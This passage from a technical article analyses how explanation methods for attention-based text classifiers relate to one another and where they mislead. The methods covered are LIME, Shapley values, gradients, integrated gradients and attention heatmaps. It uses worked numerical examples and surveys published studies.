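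β_j ≈ α_j (u_j − f) − α_{h,j} (u_{h,j} − f)

The last step also uses the fact that the g of an all-placeholder text sum to nearly Z. In the notation of the theorem, with ṽ for the attention-weighted average of the value vectors (so that W_ℓ ṽ = f), the formula is

β_j ≈ W_ℓ [α_j (v_j − ṽ) − α_{h,j} (v_{h,j} − ṽ)]

Its relative error is of order T/T_max. Since LIME recovers a linear model at any bandwidth, the formula doesn't need a large bandwidth either.

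This is the effect of replacing word j alone, from the previous section, except that the exact effect has Z − g_j + g_h in the denominator. In the theorem's limit, sampling thousands of random texts with LIME therefore gives the same result as replacing the words one at a time.

The formula passes both checks. In the plus-minus network, f is 0, so the coefficients are ±1/256. In the constant network, every output value equals f, so every coefficient is 0.

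The corrected formula has a multiplier of 1 instead of the printed 3/2, and it subtracts f from each output value. The wrong multiplier is the less serious error because it does not affect the signs or ranking of the words' weights, whereas omitting f can change both. Adding the same constant to every output value, for example through the additive constants that the analysis sets to zero, adds that constant to f and does not change LIME's weights, but it changes the printed formula by 1.5 (α_j − α_{h,j}) times the constant.

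### Words with an output value of zero

According to Lopardo and colleagues' formula, if a word's output value is zero, its attention weight has no influence on its LIME coefficient, however large the weight is. They consider this an advantage of LIME over attention weights because the last layer has cancelled the word's contribution.

But a word with an output value of zero still takes attention away from the other words. To see how LIME handles this effect, suppose every word and placeholder in the 256 positions has g = 1 and an output value of 1, except for one word with its own g and an output value of u. The other fifteen words then behave like placeholders, so the output depends only on whether that one word is present. The output f is (255 + gu) / (255 + g) when the word is present and 1 when it is absent. LIME's coefficient for the word is the difference between these two values,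 again at every bandwidth.

| Odd word | LIME's exact coefficient | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3, u = 0 | −0.0116 | −0.0059 | −0.0115 |
| g = 30, u = 0 | −0.1053 | −0.0059 | −0.0946 |
| g = 2, u = 0.5 | −0.0039 | 0.0000 | −0.0039 |
| g = 3, u = 0.9 | −0.0012 | 0.0098 | −0.0012 |

The top two rows contradict the conclusion about zero output values. Raising the word's g from 3 to 30 makes its coefficient nine times larger, because the word lowers the average more. In the corrected formula, a word's attention weight has no effect when the word's output value equals f, so this happens at an output value of zero only if f is also zero.

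They also remark that a word's coefficient will be near zero when its attention times its value matches the placeholder's. In the third row, the two products are almost equal (1/257 and 1/256), but the word lowers the output, and LIME's coefficient has the same size as those in the plus-minus network. In the last row, the printed formula has the wrong sign. The formula counts a value of 0.9 as raising the output because it is above zero, although every other position has a value of 1.

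They also describe LIME's explanations as approximately an affine transformation of the attention weights, meaning a multiple of the weights plus a constant. This holds only among words with the same output value. In the plus-minus network, all the words have the same attention weight, but half of LIME's coefficients are positive and half are negative, so no function of attention alone could produce them.

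Their more general point survives the correction. LIME's coefficients do depend on the values and the final layer, which attention weights leave out.

### Padding takes nearly all the attention

The theorem's assumptions describe an odd classifier. Every g lies between two fixed constants, and the review fills a shrinking share of the positions, so the words' total share of the attention shrinks towards zero. If each word has g = 3 and each padding position has g = 1, a review of 16 words in 256 positions gets 48/288 of the attention, or one sixth. A review of 256 words in 65,536 positions, which has the same ε, gets about 1%. The padding gets the rest, so f approaches the padding's average output value, whatever the review contains.

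This also simplifies the corrected formula. If the padding has the same output value u_h at every position, f is close to u_h, the placeholder's term is nearly zero, and the coefficient is about α_j (u_j − u_h), so LIME compares each word with padding.

The 99-token review from the experiments is far from this limit, since it fills 39% of the positions. Practical models also usually mask their padding, so it gets no attention. The denominator then contains only the words of the review, which corresponds to ε = 1, a case the theorem excludes.

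Approximating Z − B by Z then fails, because removing half of the words can remove a large part of the denominator. For example, take the 16 words of the plus-minus network again, with output values of 1 and −1, but give each word g = 3. The placeholder keeps g = 1 and an output value of 0. When s words are missing, each remaining word contributes ±3/(48 − 2s) to the output without padding, and ±3/(288 − 2s) with 240 positions of padding. By symmetry, LIME's coefficient is a weighted average of these contributions over s. At infinite bandwidth, the weights are proportional to s(16 − s). At the default bandwidth, they are proportional to s(16 − s) times LIME's own weight for s missing words.

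| Size of the coefficients | Padded to 256 | Padding masked |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, infinite bandwidth | 0.0110 | 0.0989 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.0109 | 0.0851 |
| Printed formula | 0.0156 | 0.0938 |
| Corrected formula | 0.0104 | 0.0625 |

With padding, the corrected formula is about 6% too low and the printed one is more than 40% too high. When the padding is masked, the printed formula is much more accurate than the corrected one. Each missing word then leaves more attention for the words that remain, so a word has more effect in the texts with words removed, which LIME averages over, than in the full review. At infinite bandwidth, this effect multiplies the attention weight by 1.58, which is close to 3/2 by coincidence. The multiplier would be 1 if the words had the same g as the placeholder, and it rises towards 2.8 as their g grows.

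Something similar may explain why the printed formula looked accurate on real reviews. The reviews fall between the two columns in length, and a trained network may well give its important words a much larger g than it gives the placeholder. To settle this, we would need the measured ratio of LIME's coefficients to the attention-weighted values, which the paper doesn't report.

In the three-word example, which has no padding, the printed formula gives coefficients of 1.5 for "good", −0.3 for "slow" and 1.8 for "superb". LIME's exact values at infinite bandwidth are 1.03, −0.32 and 1.85, so the formula is nearly right for "slow" and "superb". The effects of replacing one word at a time are much further off, at 0.33, −0.44 and 1.00. At the default bandwidth, LIME gives 0.70, −0.35 and 1.44, and the replacement effects are closer overall than the formula. Neither method can safely replace running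 LIME on a network without padding.

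## When do gradients and word removal agree?

A gradient measures how f responds to a tiny change in an embedding. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library with both kinds of method, correctly describes gradients as the limit of infinitesimal perturbations. Removing a word, however, is a large change. In a single attention layer, we can follow f from the small change to the large one.

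### From a slope to a deletion

Suppose we fade "slow" out of the review by lowering its score while the other words stay as they are. As the score falls towards minus infinity, g falls to zero, which is the same as deleting the word. Recall that f = α_t u_t + (1 − α_t) m_t, where m_t is the average output value of the other words. Fading a word out changes α_t but not u_t or m_t, so f moves steadily towards m_t and never turns back. The slope at the start therefore has the same sign as the whole effect:

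- slope with respect to the score: α_t (u_t − f)
- effect of deletion: α_t (u_t − f) / (1 − α_t)

For "good", "slow" and "superb", the slopes are 0, −0.6 and 0.6, and the deletion effects are 0, −0.75 and 0.86.

The factor 1 / (1 − α_t) is close to 1 when every attention weight is small, but it can change the ranking when one word has a large weight. For example, three words with attention weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and output values of 1, 6 and −2.75 give f = 0. The first two words have slopes of 0.5 and 0.6, but their deletion effects are 1 and 0.67.

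Only someone who knew that the model was a single attention head could recover a word's attention weight from the two numbers. For "slow", the weight is 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that users learn little about a function from common explanations of single predictions unless they can assume that the function is simple or robust.

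With several heads, the gradient and the deletion effect can have opposite signs. Suppose a review has two words, A and B. In the first head, A has 0.9 of the attention and an output value of 0, and B has an output value of 1. In the second, A has 0.1 of the attention and an output value of 2, and B has an output value of 0. Raising A's score equally in both heads changes f at a rate of (−0.09 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.045, so more attention to A raises the output. But A's deletion effect is (−0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.35, so deleting A also raises the output. The slope in the first head is small because A already has most of the attention there, whereas deleting A shifts all of that attention to B.

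The sign result also applies only to the score route. Gradient×Input includes the value route too, so it gives "good" a score of 1.00 even though deleting "good" changes nothing.

### Replacement adds up gradients along a line

Replacing a word moves its embedding to that of the placeholder. If the placeholder were very close to the word, the effect would be the gradient times the displacement, meaning the difference between the two embeddings. We can test this by moving each word only part of the way to the placeholder (0, 0) and dividing the effect by the fraction of the distance covered:

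| Distance covered | good | slow | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (replacement) | 0.33 | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.62 | −0.52 | 1.37 |
| A tenth | 0.92 | −0.60 | 1.75 |
| Limit (Gradient×Input) | 1.00 | −0.62 | 1.86 |

The limit is Gradient×Input because this placeholder's embedding is zero. For any other placeholder, the limit would be the gradient times the difference between the word's embedding and the placeholder's.

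Gradients and word replacement are also linked exactly, even when the replacement changes the embedding a lot. If we hold the other words fixed, average the gradient along the line from the placeholder to the word, and multiply by the displacement, we get the replacement effect. Replacing one word is therefore the same as running integrated gradients on that word alone. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words together from placeholders to their real embeddings, while the Shapley calculation restores them one at a time in every possible order. Both add up the same gradient between the same two texts, but along different paths.

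### The example in one table

| Method | Compared with | Other words | good | slow | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | no word | present | 0 | −0.75 | 0.86 |
| Replacement | placeholder | present | 0.33 | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | zero vector | present | 1.00 | −0.62 | 1.86 |
| Integrated gradients | placeholder | fade in together | 0.86 | −0.51 | 1.64 |
| Shapley values | placeholder | every combination | 0.84 | −0.51 | 1.66 |
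| LIME, default bandwidth | placeholder | mostly one word missing | 0.70 | −0.35 | 1.44 |
| LIME, infinite bandwidth | placeholder | often two or three missing | 1.03 | −0.32 | 1.85 |

Every method ranks "superb" first and "slow" last, and no two methods give a word opposite signs. The main disagreement is over "good", whose score ranges from 0 to 1.03 across methods.

The first step of that range, from 0 to 0.33, comes from the placeholder, whose value of 0 lowers the average. The rest comes mostly from whether the other words are present. Restoring "good" raises f by 0.33 when both other words are present, but by 1.43 when neither is. Two thirds of LIME's samples have at least two words missing, so the coefficient is high at infinite bandwidth. The default bandwidth puts about three quarters of the weight on texts with a single word missing, and the coefficient falls to 0.70.

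Gradient×Input gives "good" almost the same number as infinite-bandwidth LIME, but for an unrelated reason. Gradient×Input takes the slope at the full review and extends it in a straight line to zero, without ever evaluating a text with a word missing.

The close match between integrated gradients and the Shapley values has a better basis, since both methods use the same endpoints and treat the words symmetrically between them, but it still isn't guaranteed. Suppose both words in a two-word review have an output value of 1, but one has g = 999 and the other has g = 1. With the same placeholder, the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25, while integrated gradients gives 0.90 and 0.10. As the words fade in together, the first soon has most of the attention, so it gets most of the credit. The Shapley calculation also includes the order in which the second word is added first, when it shares attention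 only with a placeholder.

### When the words barely interact

Suppose f were a constant plus one term for each word, and each term depended only on that word's embedding. A word's effect would then not depend on the rest of the text. Replacement, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients would all give a word the same score, equal to its term minus the placeholder's.

An attention layer comes close to this when the words hold a small share of the attention, because replacing one then hardly changes the denominator. If we pad the three-word review with 253 placeholders, f is 0.076. Replacement, Shapley values, infinite-bandwidth LIME and integrated gradients give "good" between 0.037 and 0.038, and "superb" between 0.045 and 0.046.

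Gradient×Input gives them 0.097 and 0.095. These values are more than twice as large as those from the other methods, and they rank "good" first. They are larger because g grows exponentially with the score, which makes f much steeper at the word than on average along the line from the placeholder. Gradient×Input therefore differs from word removal here because it uses a single gradient. Integrated gradients also removes no words, but it averages many gradients along that line and agrees with the removal methods.

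### What the general theorems cover

Three papers connect gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations for any model, or at least for a wide class of models. None of them directly covers removing whole words from an attention layer.

The strongest equality is due to Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, records the outputs for the noisy inputs and fits a linear model to them. If both use the same Gaussian noise, they have the same expected result:

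Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance of the noise. For example, take f(x) = x³ at x = 1, with noise of variance 1. The average gradient is 6, and so is the slope of the fitted line. The ordinary gradient is 3, and setting x to 0 lowers f by only 1. So averaging gradients can match a regression exactly while both are far from the effect of removal.

C-LIME omits the distance weights and ridge penalty of ordinary LIME. The theorem requires continuous features, so Agarwal and colleagues discarded the categorical columns from their bankruptcy and online shopping data. On these data, about 100 noisy samples were enough for the two explanations to become nearly equal. The theorem could also be applied to word embeddings, since an attention layer is a smooth function of them, but C-LIME would then return one coefficient for each number in an embedding, based on vectors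 that don't correspond to any word. Gaussian noise also doesn't imitate the removal of a word, which is one large step in a fixed direction.

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) study a method closer to word removal. LIME for images divides a picture into patches, switches each patch off with probability 1/2 by painting it in its average colour, and fits a linear model to the outputs of the model being explained. They prove that when the model being explained is also linear, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Integrated gradients gives the patch the same value when the baseline is the painted-over image.

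For other models, the evidence for the link is experimental. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five patches with the highest coefficients under LIME and integrated gradients. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network and 0.35 for InceptionV3, which has 159 layers. Choosing patches at random would give 0.05, while 0.35 means that the lists share between two and three of their five patches on average. The network that scored 0.99 classified only 35% of its images correctly, so that result is weak evidence about models that people would use. The link also requires a smooth model. Decision trees have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients gives every patch a coefficient of zero, regardless of LIME's coefficients.

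An attention layer is smooth, and the placeholder can take the place of the painted-over image, but LIME samples text differently from images. At large bandwidth, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula makes a patch's coefficient equal to the average effect of switching it off while every other patch is on or off at random. Applied to the three words, this sampling gives 0.83, −0.53 and 1.65, very close to integrated gradients. LIME for text first draws the number of words to remove, which gives 1.03, −0.32 and 1.85. The image result therefore carries over well to this example, but only with the image version's sampling.

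*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight explanation methods as ways to approximate the model with a linear one near a given input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs where the approximation should hold, and in how they measure its error. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input, while integrated gradients shrinks the input towards zero, and both compare gradients. LIME, KernelSHAP and removing one feature at a time switch features on and off and compare outputs.

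Their no-free-lunch theorem follows from this. If d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve, then every explanation, however accurate on its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d on some other neighbourhood.

The three-word example shows why. In any linear model, the predictions for "slow" and for "good, superb" must have the same sum as the predictions for "superb" and for "good, slow", because each pair of texts contains every word once. The actual sums are −0.5 + 2.444 = 1.944 and 2.4 + 1 = 3.4. They differ by 1.456, so a linear model must be wrong by at least 0.36 on one of the four texts. The Shapley values are exact for the full review and for the three placeholders, but are off by 0.74 for "superb" alone. Infinite-bandwidth LIME is off by 0.47 for "superb" and by 0.64 for the full review.

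The theorem shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, not that anyone would care about the inputs in it. Their experiment on life expectancy data is more useful in practice. They altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how little the output changed. Integrated gradients, Gradient×Input and LIME did best when these features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The methods therefore split by whether they compare the input with a reference point, not by whether they use gradients or perturbations.

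Han and colleagues call continuous-noise methods invalid for binary inputs, such as the presence or absence of a word, and recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or single removals instead. For inputs with many discrete values, they find none of the eight methods suitable. Taken literally, this rules out integrated gradients for text. That seems too strict for a network that takes embeddings as input, because it can be evaluated at points between the placeholder and word embeddings even though those points don't correspond to words. In the padded review, integrated gradients matches the removal methods almost exactly.

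### Agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction. Researchers have also used agreement between methods as a test. Jain and Wallace, for example, judged attention weights by their correlation with gradients. But agreement between methods does not necessarily mean that an attribution is right.

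Explanation methods can agree because they share a flaw. Adding the vector (−4, 0) to every embedding leaves the output on every review unchanged, but Gradient×Input, AttnLRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline then all rank the words in the order "slow", "good", "superb", the reverse of the order that replacement gives. These three methods agree because they share an arbitrary zero point. Removal methods can also share a flaw. With the high-attention placeholder (g = 10 and an output value of 0), replacement gives "slow" a score of 0.78 and its Shapley value is 0.26, so both methods make the word look favourable.

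A shared element in the data can have a similar effect. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations for poultry disease detection, warns that a spurious feature such as constant background noise can produce high agreement among explanation methods, and among models, and so make the explanations look reliable. Models can also disagree in their attributions even when their predictions are identical, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found on 24 datasets. Agreement was strong within one class of model and much weaker between classes, such as trees and linear models. The paper derives a score that predicts whether an explanation will be stable across architectures, but a stable attribution can still be wrong.

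Models can also be trained to increase agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement an adjustable part of training. This may make the model easier to explain, but high agreement can then result from the training objective, in which case it tells us little about whether the methods are sound.

Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods on five text datasets. The mean Kendall's τ between methods was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On IMDb reviews, τ between LIME and integrated gradients fell from 0.65 for the recurrent network to about 0.1 for DistilBERT. The study used 1,000 LIME samples for reviews of up to 240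 tokens, which probably made the coefficients noisy. But it used the same number of samples for the recurrent network, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

However, τ can be low even when two methods largely agree on which words matter most. Suppose they agree on the three most important words of a 40-word sentence and their order, but rank the other 37 at random. They are certain to agree on the order of 114 of the 780 word pairs. Agreements and disagreements on the remaining pairs cancel out on average, so the expected τ is only 0.15. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports a case from SST-2 in which the heatmaps highlight roughly the same words although the average τ is 0.01.

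This can't account for all the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues also measured it on the top words alone. For a recurrent network applied to news articles, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank. Two random orderings would match in about 2% of positions, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. Gradient methods correlated with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

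The choice of measure affects agreement even with only three words. If we keep the signs, deletion and infinite-bandwidth LIME rank the words in the same order, and τ is 1. If we rank by absolute size, as Krishna and colleagues do for their top words, deletion puts "slow" second and LIME puts "good" second, so τ falls to 1/3 and the methods share only one of their top two words. This doesn't mean either method is wrong, because they measure the effect of "good" alongside different sets of other words.

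Disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet on DistilBERT and IMDb the τ between their rankings was only 0.11. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable, but if both use the same baseline, rankings this different can't both be accurate, except among words whose true Shapley values are nearly equal.

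Both papers recommend that researchers stop using agreement as a test. The first proposes diagnostic tests instead, and the second adds that people should check whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task. Intuition is a risky standard because if a network did treat "slow" as praise, a reader would probably reject the correct explanation.

Diagnostic tests can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, infidelity, is the mean squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. In the three-word example, even infidelity alone can give opposite rankings, depending on how many words the test replaces at once. If it replaces one word at a time,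 the replacement effects have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.24. If it replaces all three at once, the replacement effects have an infidelity of 1.23 and the Shapley values 0.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting has to justify the choice of test, and they work through the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar view of the explanation methods. It argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That view fits the disagreement between deletion and LIME over "good", but not the reversal caused by the shifted embeddings. The shift leaves the network's output unchanged for every text, so an attribution that changes cannot be describing how the output depends on the words.

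## When do attention weights mislead about what mattered?

The shifted embeddings that reverse Gradient×Input do not change the attention weights. Attention weights also need no baseline, placeholder or bandwidth. They are the numbers by which the network multiplies the value vectors, and anyone with access to the model can read them directly.

For one head, f = Σ α_t u_t, so each attention weight α_t is only one factor in its term. A heatmap of attention shows α_t and leaves out u_t. With one layer and one head, that omission accounts for every way the heatmap can mislead.

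### Large weights with little or the wrong effect

"Good" has half the attention in the three-word example, yet deleting it doesn't change f because the factor u_t − f is zero for this word. If that difference were slightly above or below zero, the weight wouldn't show whether deleting the word lowers or raises f. With the weight still at 0.5, deleting "good" would lower f by 0.05 if its output value were 2.1 and raise f by 0.05 if it were 1.9.

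"Slow" has an output value of −1, but its attention weight is positive because all softmax weights are. A heatmap of attention weights therefore doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output. In Lopardo and colleagues' test sentence, the two methods that ranked "popular" highest were the average and the maximum of the attention weights across heads. Neither could have shown that "questionable" lowered the output.

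A word can also have a large weight but add little to the output because its value vector is tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested for this in BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a text. Kobayashi and colleagues compared each weight with the length of the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The rank correlation was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The large weights and short vectors largely cancelled, so these tokens added little to the heads' outputs.

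BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words in the same way. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the correlation between rarity and attention was only 0.06.

Tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content are now called attention sinks. One interpretation is that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to add. The sink still reduces the weight on the other words, but a gradient may hardly show this. If a sink has a weight of 0.95 and an output value of 0, and the other words' values average 1, deleting the sink would raise f from 0.05 to 1, yet the slope of f with respect to the sink's score is only about −0.05. This may be why an earlier gradient-based study of BERT found that changing the attention to separators hardly affected the predictions.

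The length of a value vector is only a rough guide. In the one-layer network, a long value vector can have an output value of zero if it is orthogonal to the final layer's weights. Length also has no sign, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. When the final layer is known, α_t u_t is the better measure.

With several heads, the heatmap also depends on whether it shows the average or the maximum of their weights. Suppose a two-head network processes the same three words:

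| Word | Weight, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| slow | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.40 |

Averaging the attention weights across heads ranks "good" first, while taking their maximum ranks "slow" first. Suppose every output value in head 1 is 0, and the values in head 2 are 1 for "good", 1 for "slow" and 5 for "superb". The output is 1.3, of which "superb" supplies 1.0, although both rules rank it last. Deleting "superb" lowers f by 0.8, while deleting "good" raises it by 0.8. Both rules count the weights in head 1, even though that head contributes nothing to the output.

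### Different weights, same output

In the three-word example, "good" could have almost any share of the attention and f would still be 2, as long as "slow" and "superb" split the rest in the same ratio as before.

Because f is a weighted average of the words' output values, every review has a word with a value above f and another with a value below it, unless all the values are equal. Splitting the attention between just those two words, in the right proportion, reproduces f exactly. A review of 100 words may have thousands of such pairs, and each gives a different heatmap.

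Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a stronger version, in which the head's whole output vector must stay the same, not just one number. If the text has more tokens than the value vectors have components, some value vectors are linear combinations of others, so attention can move among them without changing the output. With n tokens and value vectors of length d_v, there are at least n − d_v − 1 independent ways to do this while keeping the sum of the weights at 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. The network of Lopardo and colleagues, with 256 positions and value vectors of length 64, has at least 191 such independent ways to change the weights.

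In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof does not account for how the weights are computed. A head computes its table of scores from queries and keys of limited length, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, but still not unique. The restriction is on the table's rank (the number of independent rows), so it does not affect a classifier that uses a single row, because one row never has a rank above 1.

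A much more important restriction for the one-layer network is that a word has the same score in every review, so an alternative set of weights has to work for all reviews at once. Raising the g of "good" from 5 to 15 leaves f at 2 for "good, slow, superb" but lowers it from 2.75 to 2.33 for "good, superb".

With one head, no positions and no padding, the network's outputs across reviews determine its attention weights. The outputs for "good" alone and "superb" alone are their output values, 2 and 4. The output for "good, superb" is 2.75, which is only possible if "good" has a weight of 0.625, so the g values of "good" and "superb" are in the ratio 5 to 3. The review "slow, superb" likewise gives a ratio of 2 to 3 for "slow" and "superb". Together, these ratios give the weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for "good", "slow" and "superb". This method works for any vocabulary in which at least two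 words have different output values. The weights are therefore a real property of the network's behavior across reviews, even though they can't be worked out from any single output.

Several heads break this argument. Two heads with identical attention and opposite output values cancel on every review, so their weights could be anything.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the ambiguity by splitting the weights into a part that affects the head's output, which they call effective attention, and a part that doesn't. In BERT, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks ordinary attention's peak on separators in the middle layers, which fits the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found.

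In the one-layer network, effective attention has an odd consequence. Only one number per word reaches the output, and the part of the weights that affects it works out as

f × u_t / (sum of all u²)

For the three words this gives 0.19, −0.10 and 0.38. The attention weights now enter only through f, so for a given f the result would be the same whether "good" had nearly all the attention or nearly none. When f is 0, every word gets zero, however strongly the words pull in opposite directions. Applied before the final layer, where three words would normally have independent value vectors, the method returns the original attention weights. So it is useful for finding attention that has no effect on a head's output vector, but it explains a single score poorly.

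Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, which remains a probability distribution.

### Networks that solve a task with uninformative attention

The alternative weights discussed so far are hypothetical, but Lopardo and colleagues also point to networks that reach such solutions through training. In 2023, Wen and colleagues studied transformers that learn Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets. Standard training led to very different solutions, and a single layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. In 2024, Cui and colleagues found two solutions to a counting task, one in which attention depends on the tokens and their meaning and another in which it is largely independent of them.

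With uniform attention, the formula for f reduces to the plain average of the output values. If opening brackets have a value of 1 and closing brackets −1, f is zero exactly when there are equally many of each, though this doesn't check the nesting. If one token has a value of 1 and all others 0, f times the length of the text is the number of times that token occurs. In both cases, only the output values distinguish one token from another, so a heatmap of attention would be uniform and wouldn't show which tokens mattered.

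Such a heatmap accurately shows that the network weighted every token equally, but it doesn't show which tokens mattered, since equally weighted tokens can affect the answer by different amounts.

### Shuffling the weights

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with Jain and Wallace, who tested two requirements: attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

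They tested the first requirement by removing single words as well as by computing gradients. For the recurrent network, the average Kendall's τ between attention and the effect of removal was between 0.05 and 0.44 on the classification datasets. It was about 0.375 higher on average for the model that processes each word separately. Gradients and removal also agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

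We would expect both patterns from the one-layer formulas. The frozen-attention gradient score and the deletion effect both contain α_t, but they also depend on the output value, which the attention weights do not include.

For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. In a negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but they found weights that were concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction, 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find such weights at close to the maximum possible distance from the originals.

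For a one-layer network, the second search is bound to succeed on almost any long review because two suitable words are enough, so its success is little evidence of whether the trained weights matter. Jain and Wallace report a more informative exception. When their network diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes, very different weights did change the prediction, and they suggest that a few words strongly indicate the disease. The formula shows why such words would limit how much the weights can change without changing the prediction. If one word has an output value of 10, no other word is above 0 and f is 6, then any weights that reproduce f must give that word at least 0.6 of the attention.

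Shuffling is a fairer test, and its result in a one-layer network depends on two quantities. Over all the ways to reassign the weights in a review of T words, f has the variance

(sum of (α_t − 1/T)²) × (sum of (u_t − ū)²) / (T − 1)

where ū is the plain average of the output values. Shuffling thus has little effect if the attention is nearly even or if the output values are nearly equal. In the three-word example, the six possible assignments give outputs from 0.9 to 2.4. All are positive, so shuffling never changes the classification, although the output varies considerably.

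Measuring the change as a probability can hide the variation, making a confident model seem not to depend on its attention weights. If the output values were four times as large, f would range from 3.6 to 9.6. The usual conversion to a probability turns that range into 0.973 to 0.9999, so no shuffle would move the prediction by more than 0.03.

Nearly equal output values are the more likely explanation for recurrent networks, because the mixing can leave similar information at every position. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this explanation. It modified recurrent networks to make their internal vectors differ more between positions. Randomly shuffling the attention weights then changed the output significantly, and fewer of the most attended positions had to be erased to reverse a decision.

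### Deleting until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of inputs to the attention layer itself. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which in the one-layer network is the same as deleting the corresponding inputs. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

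The first experiment removed only the item with the highest attention weight. Removing it nearly always affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen item did, or almost as much. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher than the random item's, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents.

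Next they removed items in order until the decision flipped, on the assumption that a good ranking needs few removals. They compared four orders:

- random
- by attention weight
- by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- by the product of that gradient and the weight

In all 16 models that mixed information across words before attention, the gradient order won on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, but the product of the two often did better still.

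The last result is close to what the algebra predicts. In a one-head network, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is proportional to u_t, so for a positive review the product of gradient and weight ranks words by α_t u_t. The sign of f is the sign of the sum of all g_t u_t, because the denominator is always positive. Deleting a word subtracts its g_t u_t from that sum, so deleting the words with the largest g_t u_t first turns a positive review non-positive in the fewest possible deletions.

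Ranking words by attention alone can take more deletions to flip the decision than ranking them by the product. If the example gains a fourth word with a g of 10 and an output value of 0, attention ranks that word first, and the decision flips only after three deletions. Ranking by the product puts "superb" and "good" first, and the decision flips after two.

This is the best case for using attention in an explanation. The weights are exactly those the head used to form its average, and multiplying them by the output values gives a ranking that identifies the smallest set of words whose deletion would change the decision. The proof assumes one head, two classes and no padding, so it doesn't strictly cover Serrano and Smith's models, which had more classes. It also concerns only the sign of f. For example, "good" ranks second, although deleting it alone leaves f at 2.

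The algebra also suggests why changing the recurrent models' decisions took so many removals, often across a large part of a text with hundreds of tokens. If mixing gives nearly every position an output value of the same sign, the decision doesn't depend on any small set of positions. Serrano and Smith likewise suspected that the recurrent networks spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions.

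### Does a whole network have the other weights?

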